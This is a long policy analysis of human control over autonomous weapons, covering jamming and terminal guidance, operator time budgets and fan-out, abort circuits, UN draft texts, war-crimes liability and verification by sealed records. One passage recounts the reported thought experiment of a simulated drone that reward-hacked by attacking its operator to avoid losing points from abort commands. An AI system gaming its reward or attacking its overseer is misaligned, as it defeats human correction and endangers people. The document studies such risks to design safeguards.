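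Ukrainian developers responded with lock-on drones. Once the pilot marks a target, software follows it from one video frame to the next. The simplest trackers follow a patch of pixels and can drift onto a shadow. Newer ones recognise types of object, so they can find a vehicle again after smoke has hidden it. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that pilots still flew by hand as far as the target and neural networks steered the last stretch. In August, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told 24 Kanal that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link. Software also helps drones and missiles navigate and correct their course under jamming, according to УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026).

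The reported gains in accuracy from AI guidance are large. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, told Reuters in 2024 that most units flying small piloted attack drones hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. He predicted a rate of about 80% with AI guidance. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Makarchuk's figure was a forecast by an official promoting the technology, and neither figure seems to come from a published trial. Neither measures how often a drone that loses its marked target hits something else, which matters most for civilians.

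Drones do not always need autonomy to work despite jamming. Both armies also fly drones that unspool an optical fibre behind them, and jammers cannot break that link. The fibre can snag, its spool takes up weight that could have gone to the warhead, and it typically limits the range to between 10 and 20 kilometres. Within that range, jamming is a weak justification for launching an attack that nobody can stop.

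### What can change in 40 seconds

A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 40 seconds to fly its last kilometre. If it loses its link to the pilot at the start of that kilometre, the pilot last sees the target 40 seconds before the warhead explodes. In that time a person can walk about 55 metres, a car at 50 kilometres an hour can travel about 550 metres, and a soldier beside the target can surrender.

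Artillery crews accept similar delays, since a shell may also spend 40 seconds in the air, but the shell lands where they aimed it. The drone follows its target, so if the pilot marks a truck on an empty road and the truck then drives into a market, the drone will hit it in the market.

Marking the target later leaves less time for the scene to change before the drone strikes. From 300 metres the drone needs only 12 seconds to reach the target, but a strong jammer may cut the link before the drone gets that close. Armies want guidance modules that work from longer range, but at 2,000 metres the flight takes 80 seconds, so the pilot's information is older when the drone strikes.

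Even with a working link, an operator may not have a current or complete picture. Satellite video can arrive a second or more late, a frozen image can look like live video of a quiet street, and a camera zoomed in on a vehicle will not show the bus behind it. Displays should therefore show the age of the picture. A roadmap could also set a maximum time between a human's last look at the target and impact, with a longer limit at sea than in a town. This limit would be worth applying to lock-on drones too, although they fall outside the UN definition.

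### A time budget for air defence

Air defence crews often have a reliable communications link and a clear view of the situation but very little time. Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres a second and the radar detects it at 15 kilometres, 50 seconds before impact. The crew want to destroy it at least 3 kilometres from the ship, so they must hit it within 40 seconds of detection. An interceptor averaging 600 metres a second needs 5 seconds to fly 3 kilometres. If the software takes 10 seconds to classify the missile and the launcher takes 5 seconds to fire, a person has 20 seconds to decide.

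Time for a person = (detection range − interception range) ÷ missile speed − interceptor's flight − classification − launch

| Situation | Seconds left for a person |
|---|---|
| One missile, one shot | 20 |
| One missile, with 5 seconds to notice a miss and fire again | 5 |
| Detection at 10 km instead of 15 km | 3 |
| Missile at 900 metres a second | None |

In 20 seconds, an operator can check whether a track follows an airliner's route, but cannot investigate much else. If four missiles arrived together and one person handled them in turn, each would get 5 seconds. These figures are all illustrative. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute.

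The system's default when the operator does nothing matters as much as the time available. A distracted operator may let a missile through if the system fires only with approval, or fail to stop it from shooting down an airliner if it fires unless someone objects. Requiring approval is safer in peacetime, when almost everything in the sky is harmless, but a crew under heavy missile attack may reasonably switch to firing by default.

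Against the fastest missiles, people can only decide beforehand when and in which directions to allow automatic fire, and then turn it off when friendly aircraft approach. Ukraine has more than a dozen robotic gun turrets near Kyiv that use AI and computer vision to shoot at jet-powered drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). A drone flying at 150 metres a second covers its last kilometre in under seven seconds, so the crew does its most useful work before the drone appears, for example by blocking fire towards apartment buildings.

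Singapore objected at the UN that air defences leave people no time to intervene. That objection is persuasive for the last row of the table, but it does not justify leaving a munition unsupervised while it searches a road for two hours.

### A command the weapon will obey

An abort command can reach a weapon and still fail. It may come too late, because a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 600 metres in the two seconds it might need to turn away. The weapon may also reject a genuine command if its encryption keys are out of date, or accept a false one if it has no encryption. *Hollow Control*, a Lieber Institute post, discusses the danger of cyber compromise. An intruder could, for example, control the weapon while the operator's screen looked normal.

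Software that learns from rewards can also find a way to score well that its designers did not want, a danger that *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists as "reward hacking". In 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulated drone that attacked its own operator because abort commands made it lose points. Hamilton later said this was a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation. The story is weak evidence about real drones, but it illustrates why engineers should not route the abort command through the software that picks targets.

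A separate circuit that disarms the fuse, similar to the independent firing circuit in the 2019 experts' roadmap, would be safer. It is also easier to test, because engineers can send it thousands of abort commands under jamming and during the final dive and count how many work.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". In its simple form,

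Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run without attention, and interaction time is how long an operator must then spend on it. If each drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's time, the operator can deal with four others before returning to it, so the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can handle) is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) derives the same "plus one" for robot arms, because the operator is always controlling one arm while the others work. Its aim was to keep the operator busy all the time, which is efficient for collecting training data but dangerous for supervising weapons.

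Measured fan-out varies with the task. In *Plan or not* (2014), a search-and-rescue experiment, it was 2.30 with robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 with robots that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. *FleetScape* (2026) used pilot studies to choose the size of an inspection-drone fleet. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs that took 5 seconds, and the rest took about 38 or 51 seconds, so one person could supervise between nine and twelve drones.

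These numbers do not transfer directly to weapons. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) defines neglect tolerance as the time until a robot's performance drops noticeably. A loitering munition can search for an hour without its performance dropping while civilians move into the area below. For a weapon, neglect time should mean how long an operator's last look at the scene stays valid. If that is 40 seconds in a town and each look takes 30 seconds, the formula gives 2.3, so one person can supervise two munitions.

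Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that only one munition needs attention at a time. In practice several will need it at once, and some will have to wait. The table shows the average wait in a standard queueing model in which each munition raises an alarm at random, after 120 seconds on average, and each alarm takes 30 seconds on average to handle.

| Munitions | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for a response |
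|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds |
| 10 | 99% | 2.5 minutes |

If one operator supervises five munitions, the number the simple formula allows, a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers more than 900 metres before the operator responds. An army that needs an average response time of 15 seconds or less should give each operator no more than three munitions, and fewer if every response must be that fast.

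A low average workload can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning manual tasks would take up only 9% to 31% of one operator's time, but cautions that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It proposes pausing any robot that is waiting for help, which is impossible for a munition in its final dive.

The model also assumes that alarms are independent, which is least true of swarms. If 40 munitions with the same software meet a column of refugees, they may all raise alarms at once. At 30 seconds per alarm, the last would wait almost 20 minutes.

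One answer is to supervise the swarm as a single weapon. A command to hold every attack takes no longer for 40 munitions than for four. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found that, with large swarms of simple robots, performance on some tasks did not plateau as robots were added. But an operator who sees one munition heading for an ambulance must stop all 40, and may hesitate if the other 39 are attacking real launchers or if automation bias has made mistakes seem unlikely.

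A better arrangement would let the swarm search together but attack only a few targets at a time. The rest would circle until the operator had reviewed their targets and approved the attacks, so a munition that got no answer would not attack. At the UN, Norway made a related case for limiting how many engagements a weapon may carry out before someone has to reauthorise it. Waiting for approval slows a swarm considerably, so an army that wanted to overwhelm an enemy in seconds would lose much of the swarm's advantage.

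### Comparing the designs

Engineers have several ways to end an attack or keep it within what a person approved.

| Design | Works without a link | Responds to a changed scene | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort on command | No | Yes, if someone sees the change | Jamming and delay |
| Return or self-destruct on lost link | Yes | No | An enemy can trigger it by jamming |
| Expiry timer | Yes | No | The weapon can do harm until time runs out |
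| No change to mission parameters without a person | Yes | No | It does not stop an attack |

Only a weapon that can be aborted on command lets its operator save someone who has just walked into view. Some loitering munitions already have this ability. For example, AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" feature for its Switchblade.

The right response to a lost control link depends on the weapon. A reusable drone can fly home, although it may be carrying a live bomb over its own side's troops. A munition that can't land safely should fly to a disposal point chosen before launch, because if it blew up wherever the signal failed, wreckage could fall on a town. It also makes sense for the weapon to wait a few seconds before reacting, because a hill can briefly block the signal.

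Timers are crude but dependable, and the laws of war already require similar devices. A 1907 Hague convention forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. The CCW's amended mine protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. Those periods are far too long for a drone, but the protocol shows that CCW states have agreed on failure rates for a fail-safe before.

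The rule on mission parameters protects the other designs, since a munition could otherwise reset its own timer.

### What the UN text requires

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS recommended that states ensure autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", the draft did not require that anyone be able to stop a weapon after launch. A drone with no antenna would meet the recommendation if it carried a timer to deactivate itself. The draft also barred weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters, including "through real-time machine learning".

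Both ideas were still in the text when the final session began. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, urged states to keep them. According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC pointed out that the word "can" already made some of the measures modest, since users must be able to do these things but need not do them in every attack. Israel wanted to drop the condition that a person carry out or authorise changes and to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, arguing that lawful updates may happen within limits set beforehand. Israel's version would be much harder to apply, because a tester can check whether a munition is able to extend its own search, but nobody can check in advance whether every possible extension would be lawful.

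Paragraph 36(d) of the adopted elements deals with such changes. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye reads it as allowing autonomous functions within authorised parameters, including "self-protection and navigation". Much of this is reasonable, since a drone that dodges an interceptor or flies around a jammer has not chosen a new target. But a detour might take the drone over a town, and protecting itself by attacking the radar tracking it would mean choosing a new target. Türkiye's reading permits these actions only if they fall within the authorised parameters, so the person who sets the parameters should state which routes and defensive actions they include.

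The ability to stop a weapon is central to China's position. A 2022 Chinese working paper lists five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, one of which is that nobody can terminate them once they have started. The paper appears to mean that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. If so, a weapon with a stop button would not count as unacceptable, even if jamming made the button useless. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation.

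### Can an enemy exploit the fail-safes?

Commanders object that aborting an attack when a weapon loses its link gives the enemy a cheap defence. If jamming cut the link to 80 of 100 drones, a strict rule would send those 80 home, and the enemy would need only jammers to stop them. The objection is strong in Ukraine, where armies adopted terminal guidance because jamming was defeating their drones.

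The risk of letting a weapon continue after its link fails depends on whether a person has already seen its target. If a pilot has marked a vehicle on an empty road and the drone is 12 seconds away, continuing adds little risk. If a munition is still searching for something to attack, nobody has looked at its target. A rule could let the drone finish its attack if a person had seen the target within a set time limit, and make the munition stop searching once its link had been down for a set time. An army would still lose some long searches to jamming. It could partly make up for this by using fibre-optic or relay drones, or by running short searches in places where its scouts have found no civilians.

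Enemies may also send false abort commands, or fake satellite signals that cause a drone to calculate that it has left its permitted area. Encryption with changing keys blocks most false commands, and a drone can check its satellite-derived position against its camera's view of the ground. Timers are harder to tamper with, because an enemy cannot shorten them by radio.

Militaries also worry that an enemy could capture a weapon that has disarmed itself. In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact, and later displayed copies. A munition that disarms itself and lands in a field could give an enemy its explosives, its software and a chance to learn how to deceive its sensors. But armies already lose drones this way when batteries run out, warheads fail or jammers bring them down, and no fail-safe was involved when Ukrainian investigators recovered the code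 behind the Zaporizhzhia attack. Encrypting the weapon's memory and erasing the keys when it disarms would protect most of its secrets.

A self-destruct charge also keeps the hardware from the enemy, but it can injure anyone nearby, and if it fails, it leaves a live warhead that a farmer or child could find. Destroying the munition is usually better over open country or the sea, but near homes, disarming it is less dangerous than exploding it, even though the enemy can then recover it.

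## Records, responsibility and checks on compliance

A munition that hits its target destroys most of the evidence of what its sensors detected. Suppose one of the six loitering munitions searching the road for rocket launchers blows up a crane truck and kills two electricians who were repairing a power line. Jamming had cut the link, so the crew saw nothing. A month later an investigator has to find out why the munition attacked the truck and who, if anyone, is to blame.

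### What a record must hold

| Record | What the investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, with the software's labels and confidence scores | Whether the truck matched the target profile, and whether the electricians were visible |
| Software version and target profile | Whether lawyers had approved what was on board |
| Limits on area, time and number of attacks, and any changes to them | Whether the munition stayed within its orders |
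| The operator's screen and commands | What the operator knew and tried to do |
| The order, the intelligence behind it and the names of those who approved it | Who made the decision, and on what information |
| The time of each event | What happened first |

Logged times have to come from synchronised clocks. If the console's clock is 20 seconds slow, an abort command the operator sent 5 seconds before impact will appear in the log as sent 25 seconds before impact. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the abort system had failed.

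The control station has most of this information before launch, but not the munition's last pictures. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests that a weapon that destroys itself should send its data to the control station just before it attacks, but jamming can prevent that. A shock-resistant memory chip, like the one in an airliner's flight recorder, might survive the explosion, but someone would have to find it, probably behind enemy lines. A crew that expects to lose the link should therefore save a complete record of the mission before launch.

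Even complete sensor data may not explain the mistake. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that investigators can see a machine-learning system's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it got from one to the other. Engineers can partly overcome this by running the recorded pictures through the same version of the software. If they edit out the crane's arm and the label changes from "launcher" to "truck", they have probably found the cause. They can do this only if the army has kept a copy of every version it used.

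Bo and colleagues report that the United States and Britain have both argued that automatic records could make violations easier to investigate. That is plausible if an army wants to know what happened, but one that doesn't can leave out the recorder, and the UN text would do little to prevent this. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents, but did not list what to record. The July 2026 draft required traceability, which the ICRC welcomed, but negotiators then removed the word. The US Senate committee's draft is more specific, with required targeting records and a repository of failures.

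Outsiders also have little influence over how a state investigates itself. According to Bo and colleagues, there are no universal guidelines for these investigations, and states rarely share details of their methods. Foreign investigators depend on the state's cooperation unless the UN Security Council gives them binding authority. This allows long delays, such as the Pentagon's in releasing its findings on the Minab strike.

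### Who answers for the two deaths

Suppose the investigator finds a warning in the munition's manual that the software sometimes mistook crane trucks for rocket launchers, and learns that the electricity company had told the army where its crew would be working. The army would then probably have broken its duty to take precautions, since it could easily have kept the munitions away from that stretch of road. But failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. Prosecutors would have to prove a crime such as attacking civilians, and that depends on what the accused knew and intended.

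The main treaties set different standards for the mental state a war crime requires. Additional Protocol I covers unlawful attacks committed "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary and international tribunals take this to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge", and many scholars think this excludes recklessness.

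| State of mind | War crime under Additional Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit the electricians | Yes | Yes |
| Was practically certain that the munition would hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a serious risk and launched anyway | Probably | Disputed |
| Should have seen the risk but didn't | No | No |
| Could not have foreseen it | No | No |

The operator is a lieutenant who loaded the target profile and launched the munitions. If she believed they would attack only rocket launchers, she had no criminal intent. If she had read the warning and knew about the repair crew, she was arguably reckless, so her guilt could depend on which court tried her. If the link had held, she might also have watched the munition dive at the crane truck and done nothing. The law is unsettled on whether that failure would be a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires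 states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to act, but the Rome Statute's negotiators could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

Her commander, a major, approved the mission. He is directly liable if he ordered an attack with the required intent. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This doctrine has a lower standard of knowledge, because under the Rome Statute it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes. But it requires a crime by a subordinate, so even a careless major is not liable under it if the lieutenant committed none. Some lawyers would treat the munition as the subordinate. That seems wrong, because a machine cannot form a criminal intent, and the CCW's 2019 guiding principles warn against treating such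 weapons as if they were human.

The developer is an engineer who trained the recognition software. Prosecutors could accuse her of aiding a war crime, but would generally have to prove that she knew her work would assist one. The Rome Statute is stricter and requires that she acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Poor work alone is far from meeting either standard. She may also have finished before the war began, which makes it harder to connect her conduct with the conflict, and dozens of other people may have worked on the same software. Even if she hid the crane-truck errors from the testers, prosecutors might find it easier to charge her under ordinary national law than with a war crime.

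The state is in principle the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for the acts and omissions of its armed forces without anyone first having to identify a guilty individual. It generally answers for a private software company only if the company acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. But if the state failed to review the company's weapon properly, the state itself committed a breach. Enforcement is difficult because another state usually has to bring the claim and may have no court to take it to. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. States may also dispute whether an unintended strike broke the law.

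### How large the responsibility gap is

Some critics think these difficulties leave nobody responsible. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that the law cannot assign responsibility for unlawful acts by autonomous weapons because no single actor understands or controls them well enough to be culpable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) similarly argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international laws govern human decisions but do not cover strikes like those near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia.

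The reply is that people still decide to build, buy and launch the weapon, and that commanders and states remain liable for those decisions. Some of the experts whom Bo and colleagues consulted or cite also think autonomy could make intent easier to prove. A user who programs a weapon to attack certain objects under certain conditions leaves a written record of what they intended. The list of target types in the Zaporizhzhia drone's code is evidence of this kind.

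GIGA's claim is too sweeping. State responsibility doesn't depend on one person's understanding, and a commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon is at least reckless. The gap is in criminal law, and it mainly concerns people who were careless or who took risks that some courts would not punish. This gap existed before autonomous weapons. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the crew had followed an aid worker's car for hours. A Pentagon review found no violation of the law of war, and the department punished nobody.

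Autonomy probably widens the gap, because it divides the relevant knowledge among more people. The legal standards also give officers a reason to avoid learning too much. The major may have been reckless if he read the manual's warning about crane trucks, but if he never opened the manual, he was only negligent, and a war crimes court would probably acquit him.

States can fix much of this in their own law. Some already punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat such conduct as a disciplinary offence. A state could make it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon outside the conditions its lawyers approved. It could also require the approving officer to sign a list of the weapon's known errors before each mission, so that the officer could not later claim ignorance of them. This would not cover an error nobody could have foreseen.

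### An oversight framework and its two gaps

A trial comes too late to prevent the first deaths, so armies also need routine checks on their own conduct. *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2020) sets out a framework for finding where these checks are missing. It defines accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

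The framework by Verdiesen and colleagues has three layers. The technical layer is the weapon and the information going into and out of it. The socio-technical layer is the people who work with the weapon, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. The framework divides each layer into the periods before, during and after use, which gives nine places where a check should exist. Verdiesen and colleagues then fill in these nine places with the procedures of the Dutch armed forces.

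| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Mission evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller, who directs strikes | After-action report, which goes to prosecutors through the military police |
| Technical | Setting that determines when a weapon may fire | Guidance, in weapons that have it | Assessment of the damage |

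All nine cells have an entry, but Verdiesen and colleagues found two gaps. One is in the governance layer during use, where the armed forces run the targeting process themselves and no independent institution oversees it. The other appears in the socio-technical layer when an autonomous weapon replaces an ordinary one. People still set the weapon's goals, but nobody directs the actions it takes to achieve them, so the kind of control a forward air controller exercises is lost.

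The second gap also weakens checks made after a strike. In the crane-truck case, the crew could report that it had launched six munitions and lost contact, and the prosecutors would learn nothing about the electricians. The framework is useful for finding missing procedures, but it is a poor test of whether existing ones work. It might miss this problem because the cell for after-action reports would still have an entry.

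In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) argues that requiring "meaningful human control" is not enough, partly because nobody can intervene once an autonomous weapon is on its way. That is true only of weapons without a working abort command. She proposes also requiring human oversight, which includes institutions as well as operators.

The framework does not specify what an independent overseer should do during a war. An inspector outside the chain of command could read the records each day and have the power to suspend a software version. This would be more practical than approving every launch, which would be too slow. If fog made one unit's munitions attack civilian vehicles, the inspector could suspend the same version in the other 49 units. A commander in the middle of a battle would resent this, so the suspension might have to expire after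 a day unless a more senior official confirmed it.

The Dutch procedures also have a weakness that has little to do with autonomy. Findings from post-mission reviews often don't make it into the next mandate, because the Netherlands conducts the reviews but the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

### Why inspecting the weapon is not enough

All these checks are internal, and a rival state has little reason to trust them. It may fear losing battles if it follows the rules while its enemy cheats. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden. Another AMC Insights (2026) article lists what makes verification stronger or weaker, including how much inspectors may see, whether they are independent, and whether they come automatically or only on request.

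Autonomous weapons are unusually hard to inspect because the same drone can switch between remote control and autonomous operation. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making a weapon autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch" if it already tracks and ranks targets. Armies would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their software, and any that did could upload a different version after the inspection.

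Gubrud and Altmann expected that a state would struggle to hide the large trials needed to develop powerful autonomous weapons. This still seems reasonable for large aircraft and ships, but it is much less convincing for cheap drones, which developers can test in simulation, on a small range or, as Russia did, over an enemy city.

### Sealed records of each attack

Because nobody can verify in advance that a weapon will stay under human control, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack afterwards. They designed their method for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons, except for some close-in defences, and require a person to select the targets in all other cases.

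1. The operator and the commander each have a personal electronic key, and the weapon won't work without them.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the state saves the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands and the identities of the two people responsible.
3. A recorder at the console stores the time and a hash of this file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because its design is public.
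4. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit regularly to collect the codes. The files themselves stay with the state.
6. If a question arises later, the inspectors ask for the original file, calculate its hash again and compare the two codes.

A common hash function produces a 256-bit code, so the chance that an altered file would happen to give the same code is 1 in 2^256, or about 1 in 10^77. An enemy who stole the inspectors' database would learn nothing useful about the attack from the code.

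Altmann's 2024 version adds that inspectors could wait some months, until the file no longer matters to the fighting, and choose attacks at random as well as on suspicion. Random checks work well against frequent cheating but less well against rare cheating. If 5% of the registered attacks had no human decision behind them, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those. If the share were only 1%, the chance would fall to 45%, and inspectors would need to examine about 300 attacks to bring it back to 95%.

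A matching code proves that nobody has changed the file since the attack. The times and the exchange of codes can show that the console was in contact with the weapon and that the command came before the shot. But they can't show that the target was lawful or that the operator exercised any judgement, since the lieutenant in the bunker who pressed a button because a red box appeared on her screen would have passed all these checks.

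### What a cheating state could do

Altmann acknowledges that ways of cheating still need systematic study. The simplest is to keep a second set of weapons without glass boxes. Their attacks would produce no codes, so random checks would never select them.

A state could also feed false information into the recorder. A hash can reveal later changes to a file, but not whether the original video was fake. The state could also seat someone at each console to approve whatever the software selects, which might satisfy inspectors while leaving the decision to the software. Finally, it could claim that the enemy had destroyed the files. That will often be true in a war, so inspectors could not treat every missing file as proof of guilt, but they could require a copy at a second site.

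Battlefield evidence would help expose some of this. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that are too fast for a person and for swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recommends examining crashed drones. A drone that cannot receive remote commands was very probably autonomous, and investigators applied this reasoning to the one in Zaporizhzhia. If a treaty required glass boxes, a recovered drone without one would be evidence of a violation, whatever the state's files contained.

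Kallenborn also thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. This is doubtful, because the Harpy was finding radars by itself in the 1990s. He recognises other limits, such as encryption and self-destruct charges. The victim's army also usually holds the wreck and may have its own reasons to alter it, so neutral experts should examine it as early as possible.

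The original scheme doesn't fit weapons used without a human decision for each target, which the 2026 elements allow. States could adapt it by sealing the mission order, the limits, the target profile and the software version before launch. This would work even for a munition that never transmits. If investigators recovered the munition, they could check whether its software was the version the state had sealed. They would still have no record of the final approach unless the munition's memory survived.

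### How chemical weapons inspections compare

Altmann's preferred model for the treaty organisation is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 193 member states must declare their chemical weapons and many of their industrial plants. OPCW inspectors visit declared sites, check equipment and can take samples. They also oversaw the destruction of the declared stockpiles, which ended in 2023. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, though none is known to have done so. The inspection can take place at any site, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

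Chemical weapons are easier to detect than autonomous modes because making nerve agents takes particular ingredients and equipment, and the agents leave traces. An autonomous mode can be a file that an engineer could delete in a second. Inspecting a drone base could still reveal how many drones there are, what they can carry and whether the glass boxes work.

The convention has also had trouble with undeclared weapons. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia.

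Chlorine is a closer comparison, because it can't be banned when factories and waterworks need it. The convention forbids its use as a weapon, so inspectors have to establish what someone did with it. In 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. They relied on samples, witnesses, videos and analysis of the cylinders, and took almost five years. Checks on autonomous weapons would probably look more like this investigation than like counting stockpiles. Sealed records could make such checks faster, but only if the accused state had kept the records and was willing to share them.

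### Armed groups and commercial parts

Armed groups will not install glass boxes. IHL binds them in an armed conflict, and courts can try their members for war crimes, but usually no state is legally responsible for what they do. A state is responsible, however, if it directed or controlled the group's attack. If rebels win and become the new government, their earlier conduct also counts as the state's own.

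Such groups need little equipment. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Iraq dropped grenades from hobby quadcopters that they flew by hand. Kallenborn notes that building a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. A group that wants to kill civilians doesn't need a reliable weapon that can tell them from soldiers, which is much harder to build.

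Export controls work best for complete weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its members to approve a transfer if they know that the buyer will use the arms for war crimes, and otherwise requires them to assess the risk. Bo and colleagues add that a state which knowingly supplies autonomous weapons for violations may also breach its own duty to ensure respect for IHL. But the treaty covers parts only when the exporter supplies them in a form that makes it possible to assemble the weapons it lists, so it does not cover a small computer sold to students and robotics companies. The Missile Technology Control Regime applies its strictest rules to drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, which is far beyond the capability of a quadcopter armed with a grenade.

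Governments can restrict sales of certain computers to particular countries, but a reseller elsewhere can buy them and ship them on. A much wider ban would hurt farmers, film crews and rescue services, who use the same cameras and processors. Software is even harder to control, since anyone can copy it without the original going missing. An armed group might also extract the target-recognition program from a munition it has recovered, unless the state encrypted it.

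Controlling explosives and detonators is probably more effective than controlling small computers, which have more civilian uses. It helps in peaceful countries but much less in a war zone, where unexploded shells are easy to find.

After an attack, investigators can also trace parts from the wreckage back through the supply chain, as Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, already does. Governments could help by requiring distributors to record the serial numbers of powerful onboard computers and the names of bulk buyers. A careful group could still buy the computers one at a time with cash, so these records would do more to expose a careless or complicit supplier than to prevent a first attack.

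## Getting armed forces, suppliers and states to adopt the rules

Mission limits, abort circuits and sealed records work only if armies adopt them, and an army that does may have to forgo the kinds of attacks its enemy still makes. Governments, commanders and companies each weigh that disadvantage differently.

### Why states hesitate to go first

Suppose two rival states are each considering a 30-minute limit on how long a munition may search. Both would be safer if they both kept the limit, because fewer munitions would stray over towns or start a fight by accident. But if only one state kept it, that state's munitions would find fewer targets than its rival's.

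The table gives illustrative scores for how well one state does, where higher is better. The letter c stands for the harm that loosely controlled weapons do to the state that uses them, for example through strikes on its own troops, failed missions, angry allies or legal penalties.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the limit | 3 | 0 |
| State drops the limit | 4 − c | 2 − c |

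If c is below 1, the state does better by dropping the limit whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop it and end up worse off than if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2, the state does better by keeping the limit whatever its rival does, so it would keep the limit without a treaty.

When c is between 1 and 2, the state's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. If c is 1.5, for example, the state does best to keep the limit as long as it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival will too.

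Inspections and sealed records help most in this middle range because they give each state reason to trust the other. They do less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state gains by cheating even if it knows its rival is keeping the limit. A treaty then has to penalize cheating, for instance through sanctions or lost arms sales. Real governments can't calculate c, and most have more than one rival, but asking which range a proposed rule falls into is still useful.

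### When armed forces want control anyway

Armies have their own reasons to want some controls. In 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified two friendly aircraft and killed three allied airmen. A commander can't send infantry into a valley if nobody knows which vehicles the munitions above it will attack, and soldiers tend not to use equipment they distrust. Armies therefore benefit from testing, reliable identification of friendly forces and a working recall command. The United States adopted its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, although no treaty required it.

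This self-interest protects civilians on the other side much less. A munition that passes a test for not attacking its own army's tanks may still attack a bus. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia did Russia no obvious military harm. To restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, or to cap the number of strikes, an army has to forgo some attacks, mostly for the benefit of people it is not defending. It has some reason to accept such limits if it depends on allies' bases or expects to govern the place it is attacking, but an army that is losing may stop caring about either.

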